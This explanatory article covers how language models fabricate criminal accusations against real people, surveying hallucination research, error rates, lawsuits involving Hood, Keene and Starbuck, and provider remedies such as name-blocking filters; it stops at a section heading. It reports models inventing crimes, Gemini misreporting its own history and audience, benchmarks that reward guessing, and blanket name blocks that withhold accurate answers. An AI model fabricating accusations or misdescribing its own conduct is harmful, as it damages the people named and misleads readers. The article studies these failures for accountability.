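# How AI providers correct fabricated accusations against real people

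## How a language model comes to accuse a real person

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and so do the summaries that now appear above many search results. Since about 2023, people have found false claims in these products' output that they took bribes, embezzled money, assaulted someone or killed their own children. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent model output that states something false as fact. A fabricated allegation is a hallucination in which the model produces a claim, found in no source, that a real person committed a crime or misconduct.

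The provider, meaning the company that runs the product, can respond to such a claim by blocking the name, having the model answer from search results, altering or withdrawing the model, adding a warning, apologising or paying compensation. These remedies differ in how well they protect the accused person and how much accurate information about that person they leave available to the public. For example, a filter that blocks every answer about a mayor stops the false claim but also hides the mayor's record. Which remedies can work depends on how the false claim arose.

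### Writing from probabilities

A language model writes about a person by predicting text, not by looking up a record. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the step, without checking whether the finished sentence is true. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the sentences in the training text likely.

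When a language model completes a sentence that begins "In 2009 the former mayor" followed by a name, a name that occurs thousands of times in the training text shifts the probabilities strongly towards what people wrote about that mayor. If the name occurs only twice, it hardly shifts them, and the continuation depends mostly on what the other words make likely. Those words suggest things that mayors in general do, such as winning elections, opening bridges and occasionally facing charges. Short biographies are also very common, so a model can reproduce their form and assured tone flawlessly for anybody, whether or not its weights hold any information about the person.

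*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. The researchers had it complete the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name it did not recognize. It continued with pickleball and a description of the game. Sentences that begin this way nearly always continue with a sport, so the model named one. Similarly, a question about someone's part in a bribery scandal makes words about bribery likely, whatever the person did.

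Most of what models invent about people is more mundane than an accusation. The researcher Martin Monperrus asked many models for his own biography and checked the answers by hand. He found made-up personal details, institutional affiliations, academic history and research contributions, but his categories don't include crimes. A model fills gaps in a biography with the kind of detail that usually appears there, which for an academic is a degree or a paper.

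### Rare facts, and exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known theoretical account of the cause, and three of its four authors work at OpenAI. It begins with an example in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

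Their argument about the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large text collection, compares writing with an easier task: sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting. One calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write errors, and the authors prove how many at the least:

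error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible wrong ones. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Ordinary first-stage training pushes δ towards zero. That leaves twice the sorting error, and sorting fails when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name.

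For such patternless facts, the paper gives a rule of thumb based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often, but they are more likely to miss one that appears only in a single obituary.

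The theorem applies only partly to accusations. It assumes that every possible answer was equally likely beforehand, but when the question is about someone's criminal record, the true answer is almost always that there is no conviction. A model that had learned only this pattern would rarely accuse anyone. So the theorem explains well why models get details about obscure people wrong, but much less well why the wrong detail is sometimes a felony. For a model to invent a crime, the context has to make an accusation more likely, either through a prompt that mentions a scandal or through training text in which the name appears near words about crime, as the names of whistleblowers, court reporters and judges often do.

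A second problem, as *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out, is that the framework from which this work grew does not define truth independently of the source documents. It counts a statement as a fact if those documents can contain it, so a slander copied from a website is not a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues treat copied falsehoods separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". The difference matters to the person accused, who can ask a website to take down a slander but has no website to ask if the model invented it.

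Developers then train the model further to be useful and, among other things, to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's own benchmarks discourage such admissions. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so tuning a model to score well trains it to guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same 10% guess loses eight points on average.

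"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that penalties for mistakes would ideally reflect the harm they do, but calls this impractical. Even under its proposed scoring, a false murder accusation would therefore be penalized no more than a wrong birthday. The paper does not treat hallucination as inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful. The paper also extends its analysis to models that search the web, where the same incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful.

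### A signal for familiar names

The other account comes from research on the inner workings of a finished model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions by default. One group of features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can match with a concept, pushes the model towards "I can't answer" for any question. A second group becomes active for well-known people and things, and suppresses the first. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates this second group, so the model answers. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin in the ordinary question-and-answer format, nothing suppressed the default, and the model apologised instead of answering.

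To test this, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model's answers sometimes became uncertain.

The mechanism also fails when no one interferes with it. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The features for a known name were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and co-author of the study, the model declined without any suppression. A model can therefore answer because it recognizes a name, even when it lacks the relevant fact. This suggests that the people most exposed are those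 who are only partly known, such as a local politician or a reporter with a few hundred bylines, whose names appear often enough for the model to recognize them but not for it to learn the facts about them.

The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied one small model from 2024 through a simplified copy of it. Their interventions had to be strong compared with the model's natural activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features failed to make it refuse the question about Jordan. The work shows that a model can produce a false biography this way, but not how often this causes false accusations. The two accounts fit together reasonably well, since the statistics explain the pressure to guess and the features explain one way that training against guessing can fail.

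### Four kinds of error

In the simplest case, the model invents the accusation, and no document connects the person with any such event. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, that he had murdered two of his sons. A signal for familiar names does not readily explain this accusation.

A language model can accuse a real person by reversing their role in a real event. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) recounts that ChatGPT implicated the Australian mayor Brian Hood in a foreign bribery scandal involving the banknote printer Securency, when Hood had actually reported the bribery.

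Conflation occurs when a model attributes true facts about one person to another, often someone with the same name or someone mentioned in the same article. Crediting Karpathy with another person's paper was a harmless example, but the same error can lead a model to report one person's criminal conviction as an innocent person's.

The fourth kind, misread sources, occurs when the product retrieves documents and the model misreports their contents. For example, Microsoft's Copilot described the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

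A reader can seldom tell from the answer alone which of these errors happened, and some cases fit two categories. The remedy still depends on the type of error. Real documents help a good deal against pure invention because they don't contain the invented accusation. They help less against a reversal, since a search for the name returns the articles that mention it alongside the crime. Correcting a conflation requires details that distinguish the two people, such as a birth year or a profession. If the model misread a correct article, there is no error on the web to correct.

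### What makes a false statement defamatory

Defamation is a false statement about a person that damages their reputation. English law divides it into libel, which is written, and slander, which is spoken, and *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes the test as whether the words tend to lower someone in the eyes of a reasonable person. The statement must also be published, which means only that it reached at least one person other than the one it concerns, so a chatbot answer that only the accused has seen does not count. American law also requires fault. A private person must as a rule show at least negligence, a lack of reasonable care about the truth. A public official or public figure must show actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and does not require spite. A model has no state of mind,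 so the question of fault concerns the people who build and run it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) relies on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that defamation claims have long rested on human error in the design or operation of machines, and that someone who leaves a posting online after learning that it is defamatory can count as its publisher. Notice, a message telling the provider that a specific output is false, is therefore important because the provider can no longer plausibly deny knowing about that output.

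### Where a provider can intervene

When a user asks a question, the software in many products first fetches documents. The model then generates text from its weights and any fetched documents, a filter may check the text, and the interface displays it. The provider can intervene at each of these stages.

A provider can address a fabricated accusation at its source by changing the model's weights. It can train the model further, try to alter one association, or replace the model altogether. A successful change reaches every product that uses those weights. But the weights contain no separate entry for each person that an engineer could correct. The numbers that affect the model's output about one person also affect its output on many other subjects, so it is hard to correct one claim and be sure that nothing else has changed.

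A provider can control the documents a model retrieves more easily than it can change the model's weights. In retrieval grounding, the software fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. The provider can decide which pages the software may fetch and which it should prefer. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the old answer may come back if the search finds nothing or the product skips the search.

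An output filter sits outside the model and works regardless of what caused the error. Its bluntest form, the name block, stops any answer containing a listed name, whether the model invented the accusation or misread an article. It also blocks accurate statements about the person, because it only matches names.

Finally, providers can add warnings that answers may be wrong, links to sources, and a button for reporting errors to the interface. These don't remove the accusation, but readers may believe it less. They can also matter in court, as they did when the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over an invented accusation of embezzlement.

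### How often current models invent facts about people

For a while, PersonQA, an OpenAI set of questions and publicly available facts about people, came close to measuring this. It records how often a model gets those facts wrong. In 2025, GPT-4.5 had a hallucination rate of 19% and the smaller o4-mini had 48%, according to figures Puneet Anand collected from OpenAI's documents on the blog of the software vendor AIMon. Another OpenAI comparison that year, run for GPT-5 with web browsing off, included FActScore, a test that has models write biographies. Seven models had average hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7% on it. None of the seven exceeded 9.6% on two sets of general questions, so biographies were clearly harder.

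These numbers are out of date, and they depend heavily on what one counts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT use and had a second model with web access look for errors. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of claims were wrong, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, and the second figure matters more to a person named in such a response.

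In 2026, system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, have moved away from questions about people. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no PersonQA score. Instead, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one. The second measure is close to what an accused person wants to know, which is whether a new model will repeat the accusation, but the flagged errors could concern anything. OpenAI warns that these conversations were especially prone to errors, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

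Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Error rates can be high on hard questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, reports that the model answered 60.1% of an internal set of difficult questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong.

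Much lower figures are possible. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test covering fields such as law, health and business, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of all models listed, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. For example, a model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and has a rate of 4% gives a wrong answer to one or two of the remaining 40. The rate therefore measures how well a model avoids guessing when it lacks the answer, and failure to do so produces false biographies. But the test does not ask about private individuals, so the 4% may not apply to them.

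The most relevant test comes from a smaller project, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models. The developers tested whether the model would defame private persons. They used a two-stage prompt to lead it towards a lawsuit that never happened, and also looked for biographies that were accurate enough to identify a real person but got parts of their life wrong. The model refused the great majority of requests for a biography, and when it did answer, it added disclaimers or wrote something that nobody could reasonably tie to a real person. It almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one low-resource language tested (a language with little training text). The developers judged these results better than those of other common open models and went ahead with the release. The report gives no percentages, and none of the other 2026 tests gives a rate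 of false accusations per question about a named person.

### Why one clean answer proves little

Without a published rate, people test for themselves. Someone finds an accusation, the provider reports a fix, and the person asks the question again and gets a harmless answer. That answer is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the model picks its words with some randomness.

If each query has the same chance p of producing the accusation, the chance of n answers in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. After one answer without the accusation, the bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. After ten it is 26%, and after 300 it is about 1%, close to the approximation 3/n.

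The true rate of false accusations may well be zero, but 300 answers without one establish only an upper bound of about 1 per cent. If the true rate were at that bound, 10,000 further queries would produce about 100 accusations, each perhaps seen by a different employer, neighbour or journalist. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 answers without a false accusation.

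The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between queries, but in practice the wording, the language and the model can all change. The same Claude model named a sport for Michael Batkin when it completed a sentence, but apologised when it was asked a question. The exception in the *Apertus 1.5* test suggests that language matters too. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) notes that most hallucination tests are in English and that it is unclear whether their results hold for languages with less text. A new version of a model can also do worse than the old one, as Mythos 5.1 did on incorrect answers compared with Mythos 5. A clean run of 300 queries in English is therefore evidence only for the wording and model version tested, and a provider that installs a new version has to start the count again.

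## How a false accusation is reported, and what providers do with the report

People often learn of a false accusation from someone else who asked a chatbot about them. In *Complaint*, the filing that opened his lawsuit against Google, the American activist Robby Starbuck (2025) says a woman asked him, "is it true you had all those women accuse you?" A member of her mothers' group had pulled up a biography of him, written by Google's AI, that contained assault allegations he says nobody had ever made.

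ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a button for marking a bad answer, but only the user who received the answer can press it. The accused person has a screenshot at best, and the provider may be unable to reproduce the answer because the same question can produce different ones. If 1% of answers contain the accusation, an employee who asks the question ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A useful report includes the exact question, the full answer, the product and the date. It should also include the earlier conversation, because a provider can argue that leading questions produced the accusation, as Google did in Starbuck's case.

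### OpenAI's written procedure

OpenAI treats a false statement about a person as a matter of personal data. Under its privacy policy for most of the world, people who notice factually inaccurate information about themselves in ChatGPT's output can request a correction or removal through an online portal, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. A separate document, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), covers the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a request to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI bases this request on privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so people living where no such law applies may have no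 right to insist on it.

OpenAI requires applicants to verify their identity. A representative can apply with signed written permission, and people whose requests are denied can appeal, according to ConductAtlas. Without an identity check, anybody could ask OpenAI to remove facts about a politician or a business rival. The check also means that a stranger who comes across a false accusation has to find the victim and get their permission before using this route.

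According to the wording quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*, OpenAI weighs privacy against public interests such as access to information, does not guarantee removal, and may not process incomplete forms. The decision should be easy for an invented crime, since the public gains nothing from reading about it. It becomes harder if OpenAI can remove the accusation only by also removing true statements. The form lets people request the removal of "my personal data", which is much broader than the correction of one false sentence.

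OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 1,066 of them, or 1.4%, according to its *California privacy rights reporting*. OpenAI counts the rest as completed "in whole or in part". These figures cover correction requests of every kind, presumably including those from users who wanted to fix their own account details. They don't show how many people complained of a false accusation, what OpenAI changed in response, or whether the accusation came back.

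Two American lawsuits against Google give a more detailed picture of what can follow a report, though so far mostly from the plaintiffs' side.

### Three complaints about a search for "net worth"

James Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, Keene's record was cleared, and Keene's memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

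Keene alleges that between 24 May and 27 June 2025 Google gave false accounts of him in at least four AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above its search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling that describes them. Someone who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" could read that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for the murders of three women. Each summary cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. The error looks like both a conflation of Keene with Hall, who appears in the same story, and a misreading of the source.

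Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June, and that each time Google apologised and called the statements errors made by its AI. If so, somebody at Google had read the complaints and accepted that the statements were false. The latest of the four summaries appeared almost four weeks after his second complaint.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed the case to go forward on three of the four summaries, but not on the fourth, which concerned a conviction for drug trafficking. Google had argued that readers could check the linked Wikipedia article, but Durkin replied that a factual statement with a citation suggests to readers that they need no further research. He did not yet decide whether users saw a disclaimer, which Google had relied on in a January brief, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). At this stage a judge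 must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the complaints or the apologies happened as Keene describes.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he now alleges four further false statements:

| Date in 2026 | What the AI Overview allegedly stated about Keene |
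|---|---|
| 15 June | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

The June statement matters most for judging Google's response, because it repeats one of the original four almost word for word, about a year after Keene's complaints. The two September statements came about two weeks after the ruling, when Google's lawyers almost certainly knew about the problem. They are also much closer to the truth than the murder accusations. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug offence and was sentenced to ten years, but he says that he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was not a kingpin. We can't tell from the alleged statements alone whether Google corrected part of the error or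 the summaries changed for unrelated reasons, such as a new model or different search results.

Keene argues that Google showed actual malice by going seventeen months without taking reasonable corrective steps. He has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only in connection with a particular matter. Bot Mutiny found no response from Google to the amended complaint on the docket by mid-October.

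### Posts on X, an employee's help and two legal notices

Starbuck's dispute with Google began earlier, in December 2023, when, he alleges, its chatbot Bard linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and supported the claim with articles, videos and books that did not exist. On 13 December he posted about it on X, asking for a retraction and a correction and tagging Google's corporate account, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean. That same day a Google employee, an early tester of Bard who knew two engineers working on it, contacted him and asked him to email her the details, which he did.

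On 22 February 2024 Starbuck posted again, this time asking whether Google would apologise publicly. He tagged a senior director at Bard, who then followed his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before. The part of her email that Starbuck quotes does not give a reason for her resignation or show whether his details reached an engineer who could have changed Bard.

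In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) notes that it is unclear what false information, if any, Google's products gave out between February 2024 and the end of July 2025. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google legal notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025 and formally served them through Google's registered agent, the representative a company appoints to receive legal papers. Google's legal support team allegedly confirmed receipt.

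The 22 outputs over which Starbuck is suing all came later, between 14 August and 17 October. Fifteen date from the first eight days, when his account mostly concerns Gemma, a family of Google models separate from the Gemini chatbot. In these outputs, he alleges, Google's products falsely claimed:

- that he had faced an accusation of raping a minor;
- that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order;
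- on four occasions, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

The names of the supposed accusers, the dates and the invented news articles varied from one answer to the next, so correcting one version would have left many others untouched. Starbuck sued on 22 October, five days after the last of these outputs. He wants more than $15 million and an order that Google keep its AI from republishing any statement about him that the court finds defamatory. He had settled a similar dispute with Meta that August. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), that dispute appears to have involved a different model and largely different hallucinations.

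Google does not claim that the 22 outputs are true. No one has yet proven whether anyone other than Starbuck received them or what Google's staff knew at the time.

### How notice can support actual malice

The parties agree, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. At trial he will need clear and convincing evidence of it, a higher standard than American courts usually apply in civil cases. He must also show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

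General knowledge that models hallucinate does little to show that a provider knew a particular claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI over an invented embezzlement claim, relied on such knowledge and lost. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Notifying the provider can supply that evidence. For example, the staff responsible for a chatbot might read that its claim about a man's conviction is false, have the means to stop it, and do nothing. If the chatbot repeats the claim to another user a week later, a jury could conclude that the staff let it do so knowing the claim was false, or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

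On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. She said he might be able to show that his legal notices identified the same 22 claims, that the notices reached the people who police the output of Google's AI, and that those people took no corrective action even though they could have. She did not know whether any of this was true. Neither side had given her the notices, so she did not know their exact contents.

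The condition about identical claims may be hard to meet, because a letter from July or August seems unlikely to have named the shooting, which Starbuck first records on 17 October. If the notices covered only earlier fabrications, a court will have to decide whether knowing about one false claim counts as knowing about the next. Google can argue that the notices gave it only general knowledge that its product was unreliable, as in Walters' case. Starbuck can reasonably answer that anyone who knows a product has invented several sexual assaults by one man has strong reason to doubt its next accusation against him. Recklessness may be easier to show than actual knowledge.

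The posts on X are weaker evidence because they concerned Bard and statements that Starbuck is not suing over. Adams still would not disregard them, partly because Google had combined Bard with Gemini and the two might share a design.

Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have remedied the fault. Adams answered in a footnote that Google had cited no case requiring him to do so and that she knew of no binding one at this stage of a lawsuit. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, a standard closer to possibility than to probability. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, discusses the state's unusually permissive pleading rules, among other topics. There is also a practical argument for this approach, since a plaintiff has no access to Google's filters, weights or internal messages before discovery, when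 each side must hand over evidence, and so can hardly specify a repair.

Whether Google could have fixed the problem will probably come up again, because the scenario Adams described depends on Google's staff having been able to act. In a letter to Pichai, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) describes a reply in which Google called Gemma's defamatory outputs unavoidable hallucinations and considered it enough to remove the model from AI Studio, its website for developers. If no fix were possible, it would be hard to call staff reckless for not making one. But removing a model from a website does stop it from making accusations there. Starbuck also alleges that rival chatbots, when asked about the accusations, said they were false and would not repeat them. If he can prove that, it would suggest that a better safeguard was available to Google, though not that Google could have added it to Gemini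 quickly.

### Google's replies

Google attributes the outputs to misuse of its developer tools to induce hallucinations. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that when Starbuck sued, a spokesman said, more mildly, that a sufficiently creative user can get misleading answers from a chatbot. The objection has some force, because one question in the complaint asked how many victims Starbuck has, which presupposes victims and makes an answer that includes them more likely. But he also alleges that a third party's queries produced abuse claims on 15 August, and the woman from the mothers' group described an ordinary biography. The full conversations would show how much prompting the false claims took.

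Google also disputed publication, arguing that Starbuck had not named anyone who received the outputs or was misled by them. Starbuck points to his children, his colleagues, the woman from the mothers' group and a stranger who believed he had joined the Capitol riot. Adams found this general description sufficient for now, and noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. But at the hearing, Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that finding the two strangers would probably be a problem later. Keene may have an easier time proving publication, because Bot Mutiny reports that his amended complaint names people who saw the same or similar results.

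The third objection concerns Gemini's output about itself. In one conversation, Gemini produced text stating that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people its executives disagree with. Google replied that Starbuck can't portray its AI as a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask the court to believe this one statement.

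Google is almost certainly right on the merits. A model predicts sentences about its own history just as it predicts sentences about a mayor, and it cannot count the people who read a claim unless the product gives it usage records. For example, Starbuck's complaint says Bard also wrote that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him, and he says Google did neither.

Adams still let both statements count because, before any discovery, she could not rule out that the AI had access to such information and reported it accurately. She left the case's novel issues undecided (Claims Journal, 2026). But her reasoning on publication depends heavily on the figure of 2.8 million users, which in her view links the 22 outputs to readers other than Starbuck. If discovery shows that Gemini made the number up, Starbuck will need evidence of real recipients instead. Keene's case is in federal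 court, where the standard is stricter and a claim must be plausible, not just possible, so Adams' reasoning may be of limited help to him.

### Why a provider may prefer silence or a blunt fix

A report can help the accused person only if someone at the provider reads it and acts, but reading it also creates evidence against the provider. Keene uses Google's alleged apologies to show that the company knew about the falsehoods, and Starbuck uses his correspondence with the employee in much the same way. A company lawyer who studied both cases might well advise staff to send no personal replies and admit no errors, which would leave the accused person with little more than an automatic acknowledgement.

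Providers also take a legal risk when they ignore a report. American courts have treated a refusal to retract a false statement as possible evidence of malice, as Adams points out, and a Munich court has issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to Security Management. But someone has to sue first, and few private people have the money or lawyers to sue Google.

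A provider can face more legal risk if it reduces false accusations against a person than if it refuses all questions about him. Suppose that 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot about a man, and that it falsely accuses him of fraud in 5% of its answers. A correction that lowers the rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of false accusations from 500 to 10 and keep the other answers available. But all ten would come after the provider had been notified, and the man's lawyer could argue that it published each one knowingly. Refusing every question about him would prevent all the accusations while also withholding the 9,500 answers that never contained one. The public would bear most of that loss, since nobody can sue for defamation over a missing biography.

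The law does not strictly require a complete block. Actual malice depends on what people knew and how they treated their doubts, so a provider that investigated the report, tried a reasonable correction and kept testing it would have a good defence even if the accusation came back. But neither Durkin nor Adams has had to decide how much correction is enough. Until a court does, a complete block is the easiest response for a cautious legal department to defend.

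## Blocking a person's name

OpenAI has blocked a few people's names completely in ChatGPT since about 2023. The company does not comment on individual names, so most of what the public knows about these blocks comes from users who encountered them and journalists who then tested them.

### A filter between the model and the reader

When a user asks about a listed person, the model begins to answer as usual. A separate program compares the text with a list of names before the user sees it. If the program finds a match, it stops the answer and displays an error such as "I'm unable to produce a response". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) describes this as a hard-coded filter. Both that article and Shibu (2024), in *Entrepreneur*, report that the user could not continue the chat after the error.

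The program apparently checks the model's answer as well as the user's question. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT produced the same error when a user typed one of the names backwards and asked the model to read it from right to left. The question didn't contain the name spelled forwards, so the program almost certainly found it in the answer.

A model can also learn to refuse through training, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers asked about Michael Batkin. The model generates this refusal by the same probabilistic process as any other answer, so it may refuse on one attempt and make the accusation on the next. A well-trained model can decline to discuss an alleged crime but still describe a mayor's work on the council, and it can explain why. A name filter is more reliable and much cruder, because it reacts to the same letters in every context.

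Ars Technica found good evidence that the errors came from such a filter. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, or in the Playground, a test site for developers. A refusal trained into the model would probably have appeared in both places too.

ChatGPT's own explanations of the blocks are unreliable. The model cannot observe the filter, so its explanations are guesses, like Gemini's claims about its own history. After OpenAI lifted one of the blocks, a reporter asked the chatbot why it had been unable to produce the name. The New York Times' *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* quotes the reply, "I'm not sure what happened there!" When another newspaper asked the same question, ChatGPT listed possible causes, including incomplete datasets.

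### Brian Hood and the bribery scandal

Brian Hood was an executive at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported the bribery. The criminal proceedings took nearly a decade, by his account, and ended in guilty pleas and heavy fines for others. The Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage.

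In November 2022 Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, a district northwest of Melbourne. A few months later, constituents told him that ChatGPT described him as a criminal. Its answers included the false claim that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and gone to prison (Sands, 2023, *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?*). Hood told the regional newspaper The Courier that the supposed sentence was 30 months. The answer ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places. That probably made the false part more convincing, since a reader who checked a few of the details would have found them right.

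*ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reports that Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in late March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the errors. Hood said it was difficult even to work out which company to write to. He recalled that OpenAI ignored the letter at first, then, after several reminders, replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Meanwhile, he took the story to the press.

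The Courier reports that OpenAI eventually changed ChatGPT so that the newer version gave Hood's role correctly and the older one returned an error when someone asked about his past. The block on his name seems to date from around May 2023. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader of the technology blog noticed it about a month after Hood threatened to sue.

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported on 8 February 2024 that OpenAI had "quietly settled" a lawsuit and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed the company's agreement to remove the false content. Ars Technica dates the resolution to April 2023, within the 28 days. The programmer Willison (2024), in a post also titled *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, repeats that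 Hood settled out of court.

Hood says he dropped the matter mainly because a defamation case in the Supreme Court would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. He also says that OpenAI "took no responsibility whatsoever". A Taiwanese review of AI defamation disputes, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), also lists Hood's case as one that never became a lawsuit, based on an article that the Canberra Times published on 20 February 2024, twelve days after Panichi's report.

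Hood's version is more convincing because he made the decision and his reasons are specific. His lawyer's statement may also be true, since OpenAI did stop the false output and may well have promised to. But none of these reports mentions a payment or an apology, and the April date fits poorly with Hood's memory of an ignored letter and several reminders. The most accurate summary is that he threatened to sue, OpenAI changed its product, and he gave up the claim.

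OpenAI's changes, one of which cost almost nothing, made that decision easier. They limited the damage to Hood's reputation and so reduced the compensation he could expect, which made the cost of a trial hard to justify. Wilding points out in *Test case tanks* that Hood would also have struggled to prove that enough people had seen the accusation.

Wilding wrote in February 2024 that ChatGPT 4 no longer produced the false claim, and The Courier also described a corrected newer version. Yet in December 2024 journalists found that ChatGPT stopped at Hood's name, and in *Why Won't ChatGPT Say This One Name?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports the error for "any version". OpenAI may have extended the block to newer models, or may never have limited it to the old one. Either way, people who asked about Hood could not read the corrected answer, including the part about his courage.

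### Jonathan Turley's disappearance

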